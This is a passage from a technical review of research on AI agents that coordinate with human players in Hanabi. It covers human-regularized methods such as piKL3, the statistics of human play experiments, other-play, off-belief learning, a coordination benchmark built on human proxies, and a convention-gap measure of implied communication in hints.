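| 2 | 22.36 | 23.20 |
| 1 | 22.66 | 23.34 |

They describe the result as a range of skill from average human players to exceptional ones, but less than a point separates the weakest version from the strongest. Even the weakest scores two points higher than the clone and about six points higher than the average human game on the site. All of these partners also share one anchor, so changing lambda affects how carefully they play but hardly affects which conventions they follow.

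As with two piKL-SPARTA players, each searcher wrongly assumes that the other follows the clone. Hu and colleagues accept this flaw because the shared anchor keeps both players near the clone. A sound version would let only one player search and would learn only from that player's moves, producing half as much data per game.

### A best response with a human-likeness term

piKL-BR learns by Q-learning, in which a network estimates the final score to expect after each possible move. After every move, training shifts the estimate toward the points just scored plus the estimate for the best next move. piKL-BR changes what counts as best:

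$$Q(h_t, a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(h_{t+1}, a'), \qquad a' = \arg\max_a \big[\,Q(h_{t+1}, a) + \lambda \ln \tau(a \mid h_{t+1})\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the move, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $\tau$ is the clone. Ordinary Q-learning leaves out the second term in the brackets. With that term, the agent picks the most probable move under the piKL formula, because $\tau e^{Q/\lambda}$ is largest wherever $Q + \lambda \ln \tau$ is. This term affects only which move the agent picks, and $Q$ remains an estimate of actual points. The agent also uses this rule to choose moves during training, apart from occasional random ones.

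With a lambda of 0.1, the penalty mostly matters when moves lead to similar scores. In the earlier example, an ordinary hint leads to 20 points and a strange move that exploits a flaw in the training partner leads to 20.5. If people choose the hint 60% of the time and the strange move 0.1% of the time, the strange move's penalty is larger by 0.1 × ln 600, or 0.64 points, so the agent gives the hint. If people make the strange move 1% of the time, the difference is only 0.41 points, so the agent makes the strange move. A larger lambda would block more of these moves but would also weaken the agent.

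piKL-BR trains with the piKL-IL network as its partner, and the network's lambda input is redrawn for every game. piKL-BR scores higher with each version of piKL-IL than that version scores with itself, by 1.18 points at a lambda of 10 and by 0.68 at a lambda of 1. Hu and colleagues attribute this to piKL-BR's weaker penalty and to reinforcement learning's ability to improve a whole sequence of moves, while their search improves one move at a time. Running piKL-IL for many rounds with the same small lambda should lead to the same policy, so piKL-BR is essentially a way to get there with less compute.

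### Search as a safeguard

People lead the agent into situations that never came up in training, where a network's move can be arbitrarily bad. Simulating a few moves is often enough to reveal the worst mistakes, such as risking the team's last life on a card that is probably unplayable. So piKL3 runs a search on each of its turns, limited to 5,000 playouts so that play isn't too slow.

A lambda of 2 keeps this search close to piKL-BR. If piKL-BR gives one move a probability of 95% and another 1%, the search favors the second only if its estimated score is at least 9.1 points higher. A gap that large usually means the first move risks losing the game. In the playouts, the partner follows a version of piKL-IL without the lambda input, so the agent doesn't have to estimate its real partner's strength.

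This safeguard has limits, because the simulated partner and the belief network are also trained. If a person uses a hint in a way that piKL-IL never does, the network may infer the wrong cards, and the playouts will then start from the wrong hands. Only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards are certain. The search should therefore be best at avoiding moves that are bad whatever the partner meant.

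### The baseline

Hu and colleagues compared piKL3 with BR-BC, the unpenalized best response to the clone described earlier. BR-BC plays without search. It scored 23.19 with the clone, which they thought might be a sign of overfitting.

Earlier results with piKL-SPARTA weaken this inference. One searching player with a lambda of 0.5 scored 23.07 with the same clone as its partner, and its top choice matched the human move 56% of the time. So a player can score about 23 points with the clone without moving very far from human play. Games with people are a better test of whether BR-BC had learned tricks that work only on the clone.

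### One game with a stranger

For the first experiment, Hu and colleagues recruited 56 testers through Reddit, the BoardGameArena forum, advertisements on Twitter and Facebook, and two Discord channels for Hanabi enthusiasts. Each tester played one game with BR-BC, one with piKL3 and one with a human expert, in random order. The experts came from a well-known Discord group and had each played for more than 500 hours.

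The researchers tried to keep testers from telling the partners apart. They gave everyone random usernames, turned off chat and replays, and made the agents wait before moving, usually longer when several moves looked about equally good. Testers got a gift card of $40 or $80 for completing their games, and the experts earned money for their time. Neither payment depended on the score. Testers rated their own skill:

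| Testers | With a human expert | With BR-BC | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0 | 0 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

According to the paper's abstract, piKL3 outperforms human experts in this setting. Its lead is 2.64 points, with a standard error of about 1.9 if the games are treated as independent, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is stronger for the 42 testers who did not call themselves experts. They averaged 11.7 with human experts, 16.7 with BR-BC and 16.5 with piKL3. Both agents' leads are about five points, a little more than twice the standard error. This is decent evidence that the agents were better partners than human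 experts for ordinary players, although it comes from pooling three of the four groups after the fact.

Much of the spread comes from strict scoring, which gives zero to a team that loses all its lives. A standard error of 1.47 over 56 games implies a standard deviation of 11 for individual scores, which is possible only if many games ended at zero. If the teams that kept at least one life averaged 22 points, about a third of the games with human experts ended at zero, compared with a little over a fifth of those with piKL3. In an earlier test with people, described in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020), teams playing with the better of two agents lost all their lives in 45% of games but kept their points. The 2022 experiment therefore measured mainly how often pairs of strangers avoided losing all their lives, and much less how well they played otherwise.

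The experts' trouble with weaker players probably has more to do with conventions than with skill. The standard error for the 14 games between experts is too small for any of them to have ended at zero. Experts easily recognize each other's convention sets, but a beginner given the same hints may not know how to make the inferences the expert expects. With no chat and only one game, neither can correct the misunderstanding. Many advanced players also rarely play the standard two-player game and mostly play with people they know, so the task was unusual for them too.

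The experiment provides almost no evidence on whether piKL3 is better than BR-BC. Over all 56 games, piKL3 scored 25 more points in total than BR-BC, and 20 of those came from one game with a newcomer. BR-BC was slightly ahead among beginners and intermediate players, and piKL3 was ahead among experts. None of these differences is much larger than its standard error.

### Repeated games with experts

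Hu and colleagues suspected that piKL3 would have a clearer advantage with experts, because it had trained with stronger partners and used search to catch mistakes. They invited experts to play up to 20 games each, alternating between the two agents. The experts knew which agent they were playing with and earned $0.60 per point, but nothing for games in which the team lost all its lives.

| | BR-BC (111 games) | piKL3 (113 games) |
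|---|---|---|
| Average score | 21.21 ± 0.59 | 22.23 ± 0.52 |
| Perfect games | 22.52% ± 3.96 | 31.86% ± 4.38 |

The p-values are 0.097 for the average score and 0.058 for perfect games. Hu and colleagues call both results strongly suggestive. The standard errors give almost exactly these values under a one-sided test, which checks only whether piKL3 is better. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11. A one-sided test is defensible for a hypothesis stated in advance, but the results are still weak evidence.

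A one-point lead means more at this level than at lower scores. Hu and colleagues report that training an agent from 20 points to 21 takes about as much time and data as getting it from zero to 20. piKL3 also had 36 perfect games to BR-BC's 25, which is encouraging because a perfect score is often much harder than 23 or 24 with the same deck. However, a team that loses its last life forfeits more than 20 points, so five fewer lost games would be enough to produce the whole difference between the two averages.

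The simple standard errors treat all games as independent observations, although there must have been at least 12 experts, each of whom probably played many games. Some experts may have been better players than others or played better with one of the agents. Alternating between the agents helps balance out these differences, and the analysis could have used that design by comparing each expert's average with one agent to their average with the other.

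Experts also did better with both agents than in the first experiment, where the 14 expert testers had averaged 19.29 with piKL3 and 16.93 with BR-BC. The small number of games in the first experiment may explain this. But the experts in the second experiment knew that their partner was a program, earned money for each point and could learn how it played over several games. Part of their score may therefore come from adapting to the agent, which is useful in practice but isn't what piKL3 was designed to achieve.

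Even if piKL3 is really better, the experiments don't show why. It differs from BR-BC in its training partners, its human-likeness term and its search during play, and Hu and colleagues did not have the budget to test versions with only some of these. The search alone might account for the lead, since avoiding one disaster is worth so many points. Testing BR-BC with the same search would be especially useful.

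Hu and colleagues compared the agents by score. But *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports that the final score in Hanabi only weakly predicts how much people like playing with an AI agent.

### Whose habits the anchor contains

The anchor in these experiments models BoardGameArena players, and Hu and colleagues say that experts tend to play elsewhere. This is one of their explanations for why both agents were worse partners for expert testers than human experts were.

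The available data support the idea that the two groups differ. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, released 1,858 two-player games from hanab.live, whose players use the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies. These games average 23.37 points, compared with 15.88 in the BoardGameArena training set. The lowest score in the released games is 13, so the set contains no games lost on lives, and the gap therefore overstates the difference in skill. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, also expect hanab.live players to be near the upper end of convention use.

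Records of online games can also be biased. Bard and colleagues noticed that people in online Hanabi rooms often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* reports that the clone predicted 63.6% of moves across all test games and 67.4% in games that scored at least 20. The clone is therefore not worse at predicting good players on BoardGameArena, although selecting games by their result also changes the sample in other ways. The difficulty more likely comes from conventions that BoardGameArena players seldom use. If an expert hint is rare in the records, the clone gives it a low probability, and the penalty then discourages the agent from giving it. At a lambda of 1, a piKL-IL partner would need to expect 4.6 more points from that hint to rank it equally with one that people give 100 times as often. So the strongest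 simulated partners play better than most people on BoardGameArena but still communicate like them.

Training on expert games would make the agent play more like experts, but it might then play less well with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest another solution, a penalty that adapts to each partner over repeated games. They say the method's main limitation is that it needs a large set of human games. Recruiting people for the tests was also difficult. Dizdarević and colleagues later replaced human testers with human proxies to make such tests cheaper and repeatable.

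## Coordinating without records of human games

piKL3 started from about 235,000 recorded games, and few cooperative tasks come with records like that. Some of the same researchers had earlier tried to do without them. On their view, agents fail with strangers because self-play lets the copies settle arbitrary questions by private agreement. An agent that never relies on such agreements should get along with any sensible partner, including people it has never seen play.

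Researchers test whether agents can coordinate with unfamiliar partners by training several agents separately with the same method and pairing them without any warm-up, a task called zero-shot coordination. The resulting cross-play scores are much easier to collect than games with people. An agent that can't cooperate with others trained separately by the same method probably can't cooperate with a person either. Success in cross-play is weaker evidence about play with people, because they did not learn the game by that method.

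### Other-play

Suppose two strangers must each pull one of ten levers without talking, and they score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. As in the matching game, self-play settles on any one of the nine, so two separately trained agents match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* introduced this example along with other-play, a method that picks the 0.9 lever because it is the only one a stranger can single out by the same reasoning.

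The designer lists the game's symmetries, meaning the ways to swap labels that leave the game unchanged. The agent then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big)$$

where $J$ is the team's average score, $\Phi$ is the set of relabelings and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy with its labels swapped. An agent that always pulls the third lever now meets partners who pull the third lever only one time in nine, so training moves it to the 0.9 lever.

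In Hanabi, the colors are symmetric, so other-play shuffles the five colors separately for each player at the start of a game. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives an example of a convention that self-play tends to produce, in which a blue hint tells the partner to play the first card from the left. This convention fails under other-play because a card that one player sees as blue may be yellow to the other. A hint still conveys its literal meaning, because each player's colors stay the same for the whole game.

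Agents trained by ordinary self-play averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with separately trained agents. Adding other-play raised the average with separately trained agents to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the network also learned to predict which of its cards were playable. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, with standard errors of about 1.2. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the other-play team did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. An agent with hand-written rules had averaged about 15 with people in 2017, though with different testers.

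Other-play removes only the conventions that depend on the symmetries it is given. One agent trained this way used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colors are shuffled. Most runs settle on a more sensible convention. According to *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, other-play agents tend to signal a playable card by hinting its rank.

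Other-play also can't discover which of several equal options people have chosen. In the earlier matching game, where people always choose A, an other-play agent picks at random if A and B give the same reward. If the reward for B is 1.1, the two options are no longer symmetric, so the agent always picks B and scores 0 with people. The proof that other-play is the best method to agree on assumes that the options have no names. But people use names and shared associations to coordinate, as when two friends who lose each other in New York both head for the same landmark.

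### Off-belief learning

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, go after arbitrary conventions in general. Their agent chooses its moves on the assumption that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ produced everything that has happened so far, and that everyone will follow the new policy $\pi_1$ from now on:

$$\pi_1(a \mid h) \propto \exp\left\{\frac{Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(h, a)}{T}\right\}$$

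Here $h$ is the history the player has seen, $T$ is a small temperature, and $Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}$ is the expected score under that assumption. If $\pi_0$ moves at random, a partner's hint conveys only its literal content.

In one example game, Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess scores 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and declining to guess scores 0.5. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to lift a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Agents trained by self-play use the light and score 10 with copies of themselves. But about half the training runs give the light the opposite meaning, so pairs of agents from separate runs average around zero.

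With off-belief learning, Bob reads the light as if a random Alice had operated it. He learns nothing from it, so his best reply is to decline for 0.5. Alice takes this into account and values the light at 0.5, quitting at 1, and lifting the barrier at 10 − 5 = 5. She lifts the barrier, and so does every other Alice trained this way.

The method leads to one answer because it removes a circular dependency. In self-play, the meaning of a signal depends on the players' policy, and the policy depends on what signals mean, so many combinations are consistent. Fixing $\pi_0$ fixes the meaning of past moves in advance. Each move then has a definite value, which can be worked out backward from the last move of the game.

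For Hanabi, the researchers trained a belief network to predict a player's cards from games played by $\pi_0$. During training, the program drew a hand from this network, simulated the next moves with it and learned from the simulated result instead of the real one. Both color and rank were known for more than 60% of the cards played by the level-1 agent, whose $\pi_0$ is random. For level 2, the level-1 agent becomes the new $\pi_0$, which allows simple inferences. If a partner passes up an apparently good move, for example, a level-2 agent can infer that the partner may have seen a reason against it. Each further level adds another step of inference.

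| Agent | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With a clone of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level-1 row shows that two players can average nearly 21 points with no conventions. Level 4 scored almost twice as much with the clone as other-play did. Most of the gain came by level 2, though, and the higher levels did not help with every partner. With an agent that signals mainly by color, the score rose from 13.21 at level 1 to 21.78 at level 4, but with one that signals by rank, it peaked at 15.99 at level 2 and then fell to 14.46.

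Off-belief learning needs players to move in turn. If two players choose at the same moment, as in the matching game, there are no past moves to reinterpret, so the method is the same as self-play. A designer can put the players in an artificial order and hide each choice until all have moved, but the result may depend on the order. The published method also covers only fully cooperative games, so it does not directly apply to Diplomacy.

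The best off-belief scores with a clone are well below those of agents trained on human games. In the paper on piKL3, Hu and colleagues write that methods without human data score around 16 points with a clone, while piKL3 and BR-BC score around 23. They left the earlier methods out of their tests because they thought a direct comparison with agents that use human data would be unfair. The earlier work used a similar but slightly stronger clone, which should have raised its scores, so the difference in clones can't explain the gap. A more serious problem is that BR-BC scored 23.19 with the same clone it had trained against, whereas the off-belief agents had not trained with theirs. The seven-point gap therefore probably overstates the benefit of using human data.

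### Training with a population

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many partners instead of one. The designer first trains several self-play agents from different random starts and saves versions of each at different stages of training. The early versions stand in for unskilled partners. A new agent then learns a best response to the whole collection. DJ Strouse and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 with Overcooked, a game where players cook together in a shared kitchen.

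Training with a population of partners does not help much in a single round of the matching game. Half of the population chooses A and half chooses B, so no reply averages more than 0.5. In a longer game, the agent can learn to watch its partner and adapt, which training with one fixed partner never requires. But it learns to recognize only the kinds of partner that self-play produces, and those partners may not use human conventions. The researchers who developed other-play had also tried training a population for Hanabi, but it did not produce high cross-play scores.

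### What people prefer

In 2021, Ho Chit Siu and colleagues studied whether the score in Hanabi reflects what people want from a partner. Participants played with a rule-based agent and with a learned one. They scored about the same with both but preferred the rule-based agent.

One likely reason is that designers of rule-based agents write human habits into them. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) notes that such agents follow conventions people already use and often explicitly model what the human player is thinking. SmartBot, the strongest rule-based agent that *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* compared, also plays by common human conventions. A learned agent can score as many points with moves that baffle its partner.

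*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems, drawing partly on data from 94 people who each played two rounds of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned one. Researchers cannot use such questionnaires in tests with simulated people.

### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

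In 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues published a test that replaces human partners with human proxies. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, the H-Group players' site, and built two proxies for each number of players.

Each proxy began as a clone. The clones were brittle, especially with three players, where teams of clones lost all their lives in 71% of games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore continued training them in self-play while minimizing

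$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-play}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{clone}} \parallel \pi_{\text{proxy}})$$

where the first term is the ordinary training loss for a higher score, and $\lambda$ is between 0.1 and 0.3. So the judges in this contest are themselves products of human regularization, with the KL divergence in the reverse direction from piKL's. Afterward they lost all their lives in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies averaged about 22.8 with themselves, three to four points more than their clones, and the three-player ones about 21, a gain of roughly 15.

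The researchers checked in several ways that the proxies still played like people:

- The proxies cooperated well with the original clones.
- In two-player games that neither had trained on, the proxies' top choice was the human move 63% of the time, compared with 67% for the clones. With three players, it was 44% against 51%.
- The proxies gave hints about as often as people did, and knew about as much about the cards they played.
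- In one game that the researchers went through move by move, 88% of the moves followed the H-Group conventions.

They also trained versions from a single clone with different penalty weights $\lambda$. Without a penalty, the agent scored much higher in self-play than the clone did, but it cooperated badly with the clone and matched only 33% of human moves. The match rate rose to 57% with a $\lambda$ of 0.08 and to 66% with a $\lambda$ of 0.3, close to the clone's 67%.

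These checks all compare the proxies with records or with other programs. No person has played with them in the published work, and the researchers say this test still has to be done. Long self-play has also made the proxies steadier than their clones in unfamiliar situations, and perhaps steadier than a confused human partner would be.

Entrants never receive the proxies. They register in advance and play with them over the internet once, for 1,000 games at each number of players. In three-player games, the entrant may hold one seat or two. To encourage methods that work with little data, Dizdarević and colleagues released only 3,079 games, with 1,000 per number of players for training and the rest for validation. Their own entries used the same limits. In an optional second task, entrants predict human moves.

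| Agent | Recorded human games | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| BR-BC | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Clone improved by penalized self-play | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
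| Self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| DeepSeek-R1 with written conventions | None | 9.91 (0) | 14.62 (18) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | None | 5.43 (0) | 14.38 (18) |
| Clone | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| BR-BC with a clone of the full records | All | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| Proxies with each other | All | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

Off-belief learning won the two-player contest without training on human games. It had no three-player entry only because no trained three-player agent was available. It also scored four points more with these proxies than with the clone in the 2021 test, which suggests that the earlier clone's blunders caused part of the shortfall in that test. The off-belief agents use conventions less than hanab.live players do.

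The human-regularized entry did poorly. It was trained with the same method as the proxies, but its anchor was cloned from 1,000 games instead of 100,000, and that clone could barely finish a game with the proxies. Penalizing an agent for deviating from such a weak model keeps it near bad play. BR-BC used the same clone as a training partner, after a phase of self-play, and did much better with two players, though not with three.

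With the full records, BR-BC beat off-belief learning by 1.5 points, but the comparison favored BR-BC because its training partner and the proxies came from the same records. In two-player Hanabi, using about 100,000 human games improved the score by at most a point or two over the best method that used none, and using 1,000 games gave no improvement with any method the researchers tried.

Fictitious co-play trained an agent to play with 36 self-play agents, using four saved versions of each. It scored about four points higher than plain self-play in two-player games and about five higher in three-player games, so varied partners helped, but half of its three-player games ended at 6 points or lower. Dizdarević and colleagues trained only one such agent because training took so much compute.

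The agents ranked differently at predicting human moves. BR-BC had a cross-entropy of 10.82 on two-player human moves. Guessing uniformly among Hanabi's 20 possible moves would give about 3, so BR-BC was often nearly certain of a move that people didn't make. Off-belief learning scored 1.33 and the weak clone 0.86. Playing well with human-like partners is therefore quite different from playing as they do, and a team that needs both abilities has to train for each.

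### Language models as players

DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason at length before answering, received each position as text and chose a move. The researchers did not train it on Hanabi games. Describing the basic H-Group conventions in the prompt added 4.5 points with two players and almost nothing with three. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score in the three-player table, but it played only 100 games per setting, and its lead of 0.6 over the next entry is probably smaller than its standard error. With two players, at least half of its games scored zero. The rules in the paper's appendix also swap two numbers, giving the team eight lives and three hint tokens. If the model received that text, it may have played too riskily.

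Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models at Hanabi in teams of two to five copies of the same model. Models trained to reason generally averaged more than 13 points and the others less than 10. The best averaged 15 to 18, compared with roughly 18 to 23 for experienced people. Teams kept their points after losing all their lives, and each model played only ten games per team size, so scores such as DeepSeek-R1's average of 14.2 in pairs are not comparable with the Challenge's. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better.

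A longer prompt listed the possible identities of every card, gave strategy advice and included an instruction to calculate probabilities. It improved most of the reasoning models but made nearly all of the others worse.

Ramesh and colleagues also mixed different language models in one team. They report that a mixed team reliably scores between what the weaker and stronger models each score when playing with copies of themselves, whereas self-play agents can drop from 24 points to 3. One explanation is that the models learned from much the same human writing and interpret hints in similar ways. Another is that they use few conventions and rely mostly on literal information, as the level-1 off-belief agent does, so they have few conventions that could conflict. Pairing language models with people who use strong conventions would help to distinguish these explanations.

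### Whether human text counts as human data

None of the language models above needed to learn from a database of human Hanabi games. But the rules, strategy guides and H-Group conventions are all on the public web, so a model's training text may well have included them. In one version, DeepSeek-R1 also received a written summary of its partners' conventions, which is a compact form of human data. These agents can be said to use "no human data" if that means no game records. Only other-play, off-belief learning and fictitious co-play are evidence that compatibility with people came from the structure of the game alone.

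Giving DeepSeek-R1 a summary of the H-Group conventions nearly doubled its two-player score, which suggests that it had not been applying them from memory. It may still have known the conventions without recognizing that they applied. A newly invented game with the same structure would be a cleaner test, because nobody would have written about it.

Rule-based agents also depend on human knowledge, since their designers code human conventions by hand, and other-play needs someone to list the game's symmetries. Written knowledge is often available where records of play are not, and it can replace a policy cloned from human games. Ramesh and colleagues describe Instructed RL, a 2023 method in which a language model turns human-written instructions into a prior that guides a smaller agent's training toward conventions people can follow. This prior fills the role of piKL's anchor policy without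 any recorded games.

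## Measuring the conventions in human Hanabi play

The agents in the last two sections that learned from human games all depend on a network that predicts human moves. It can be unclear what such a network has learned about hints, even if it predicts most moves correctly. Most Hanabi conventions concern what a hint implies beyond the cards it points out, so a useful model of human play has to capture these implications too.

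### Literal and implied content

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what speakers say from what they imply. A driver who has run out of gas asks for help, and a passerby mentions a gas station around the corner. The passerby didn't say the station is open, but the driver concludes that it is, because the remark would otherwise be pointless. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. It depends on the listener's expectation that speakers cooperate, for example by keeping to the point and avoiding ambiguity.

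The literal content of a Hanabi hint is which cards match it and which don't. The implied content is what a player can infer from the partner's choice to give that hint at that moment instead of another. Bard and colleagues note that players can work out some of this "even without established conventions" by assuming that the partner wants to be useful. Conventions settle cases where this assumption leaves several readings open.

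Players on hanab.live have written many of theirs down. They call hints "clues", and the H-Group beginner's guide distinguishes play clues, which promise that the partner can play a card, from save clues, which keep the partner from discarding one. Two of its other rules show how much a single hint can convey:

- Single focus: every clue is about one card, even if it matches several.
- Good Touch Principle: players give clues only about cards that the team will eventually play.

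Suppose the green stack has reached 2, and a play clue identifies two green cards in a player's hand. From the clue alone, each could be any green card the player can't see elsewhere. Under the two rules, the card in focus is the green 3, and the other must be the 4 or the 5, because the team has no use for a 1, a 2 or a second 3. Further rules determine which card is in focus.

H-Group's *learning path* arranges the whole system in 25 levels. The system also gives meaning to moves other than hints. According to H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, players use certain discards to promise that another player holds the second copy of the card.

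Other players on the same site use different systems. A player with no better move has to discard, and the partner needs to know which card is at risk. In the H-Group system, it is the oldest card without a clue. *Contextual Conventions for 2P No Variant Hanabi*, a community document for the two-player game, shares the Good Touch Principle but protects the four rightmost cards of the opening hand, so the first discard comes from the left end. Either rule works if both partners follow it. A clone trained on both groups faces the problem of the two clubs in the matching game.

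### Agents that reason about hints

Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba (2017), in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*, wrote a simple model of how people read hints and built an agent around it, without training on any games. Their agent, Intentional, chooses a hint in three steps:

1. It decides what it wants the partner to do with each card: play it, discard it, keep it, or discard it if necessary.
2. For each possible hint, it predicts the partner's reaction. It assumes that the partner will want to play any card the hint points out that could be playable, and otherwise to discard it if it could be expendable.
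3. It rejects every hint that would lead to an unwanted play or discard. It scores the rest, with three points for each intended play and one or two for each acceptable discard, and gives the best one.

A second agent, Full, also applies the prediction rule to the hints it receives, so it plays a card that might be playable when its partner gives a hint about it. The baseline, Outer, plays only cards it knows to be playable, and gives random hints when it has no better hint to give.

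In simulations, two copies of Full averaged 17.1 points and two copies of Outer averaged 12.8, but Full and Outer together averaged only 6.9. Full treats Outer's random hints as requests.

Eger and colleagues then recruited 224 people, who played 1,211 games with randomly assigned agents. Teams kept their points after a third mistake. In the participants' first games, Intentional scored significantly higher than both other agents. Over all the games, Full also scored higher than Outer, and the difference between Full and Intentional was no longer significant. As participants played more, their scores improved slightly with Full but fell with Outer, perhaps because they had come to expect purposeful hints.

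People also seem to notice whether an agent reasons this way. Fukushima and colleagues describe *Implicit Communication of Actionable Information in Human-AI teams* (Liang, Proft and colleagues, 2019), a study with 246 completed surveys. They report that 41% of participants who played with an agent based on implicature judged their teammate to be human, compared with 24% for a baseline based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. This is evidence that implied meaning makes an agent seem more human, but it doesn't measure how well participants understood the agent's hints.

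### The convention gap

Fukushima and colleagues looked for a way to detect implied communication from the record of a game alone. For each card someone played, they calculated the probability that the play would fail if hints had only their literal content. They then compared the average of these probabilities with the share of plays that did fail:

$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

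Here $N$ is the number of plays, $\hat p_i$ is the literal failure probability of play $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded. A positive gap means players failed less often than expected from the literal information.

In their example, hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3. Eight cards that the player can't see fit the hints: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, the blue 2 and the blue 5, and two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the blue 4s are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If only 10 of 100 such plays failed, the gap would be 52.5 percentage points.

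Now suppose the partner points out this card as the only red one in the hand. It could still be any of four cards, and only the red 2 is playable, so the probability that playing it fails, based only on the hint's literal content, rises to 75%. A player who reads the hint as a play clue becomes more confident and plays the card. But if the card was next to be discarded, the hint could be a save clue for the last red 3 or 4, and the team would lose a life by playing it.

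Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games under three conditions:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results. A partner who picks one of the player's cards at random and names its color or rank meets this condition.
- The player whose plays count uses only the record of the game, without outside information such as chat.

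Under these conditions, every deal that fits the record is equally likely, because the partner would have been equally likely to make the same choices with any of them. The literal probability is therefore correct for every card in the hand, and no method of choosing cards can produce a gap. If the shuffle is fair and the player has no outside information, a lasting gap shows that the partner's choices carried information beyond their literal content.

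A gap of zero doesn't show the opposite, because an agent that plays only cards it is certain are playable has a literal failure probability of zero and never fails, whatever its partner's hints imply.

### Human pairs and mixed pairs

For human pairs, Fukushima and colleagues took the 1,500 most recent standard two-player games on hanab.live in February 2026. After they removed unfinished games and games or players that looked automated, 425 games by 155 people remained. For games between people and AI agents, they used a later, larger release of the data that Eger and colleagues collected, which has 228 participants. For AI pairs, they simulated 4,900 games among seven rule-based agents.

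| Players | Plays | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with an AI partner | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| AI pairs | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

The gap in human pairs has a 95% interval of about 24.5 to 27.8 points, so it is far too large to be chance. Dropping unfinished games doesn't explain it, since the gap in those games was slightly larger. But we can't rule out from the logs that the players chatted. The gap is also probably smaller for casual players, who rely less on conventions.

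The figure for AI pairs is less informative because 82% of their plays were certain to succeed and so could not contribute to a gap. On plays with some literal risk, the gap was +45.2 points for human pairs, +25.2 for people with AI partners and −3.5 for AI pairs.

In human pairs, most of the gap between expected and actual failures came from cards the partner had pointed out exactly once, which made up 65% of plays. Based on literal information alone, 41.1% of these plays would have been expected to fail, but only 5.5% did. Human pairs also sometimes played cards that no hint had pointed out. The expected failure rate for these plays was 68.5%, but only 22.3% failed. When people made such plays with AI partners, 84.3% failed, more than the expected 72.2%. One explanation is that people drew conclusions from the agent's behavior that would have been right with a human partner.

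Human players consider more than which card looks safest. In human pairs, the card with the lowest literal failure probability would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card the player chose. Always playing the most recently hinted card would have failed 26.7% of the time. The timing of hints helped predict which card people played, but they evidently combined it with other clues.

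### Differences between AI partners

The same people did much better with some agents than with others:

| Partner | Literal failure probability | Actual failures | Gap (points) | Failures when people played right after a hint | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 | 7.6% | 7.2 |
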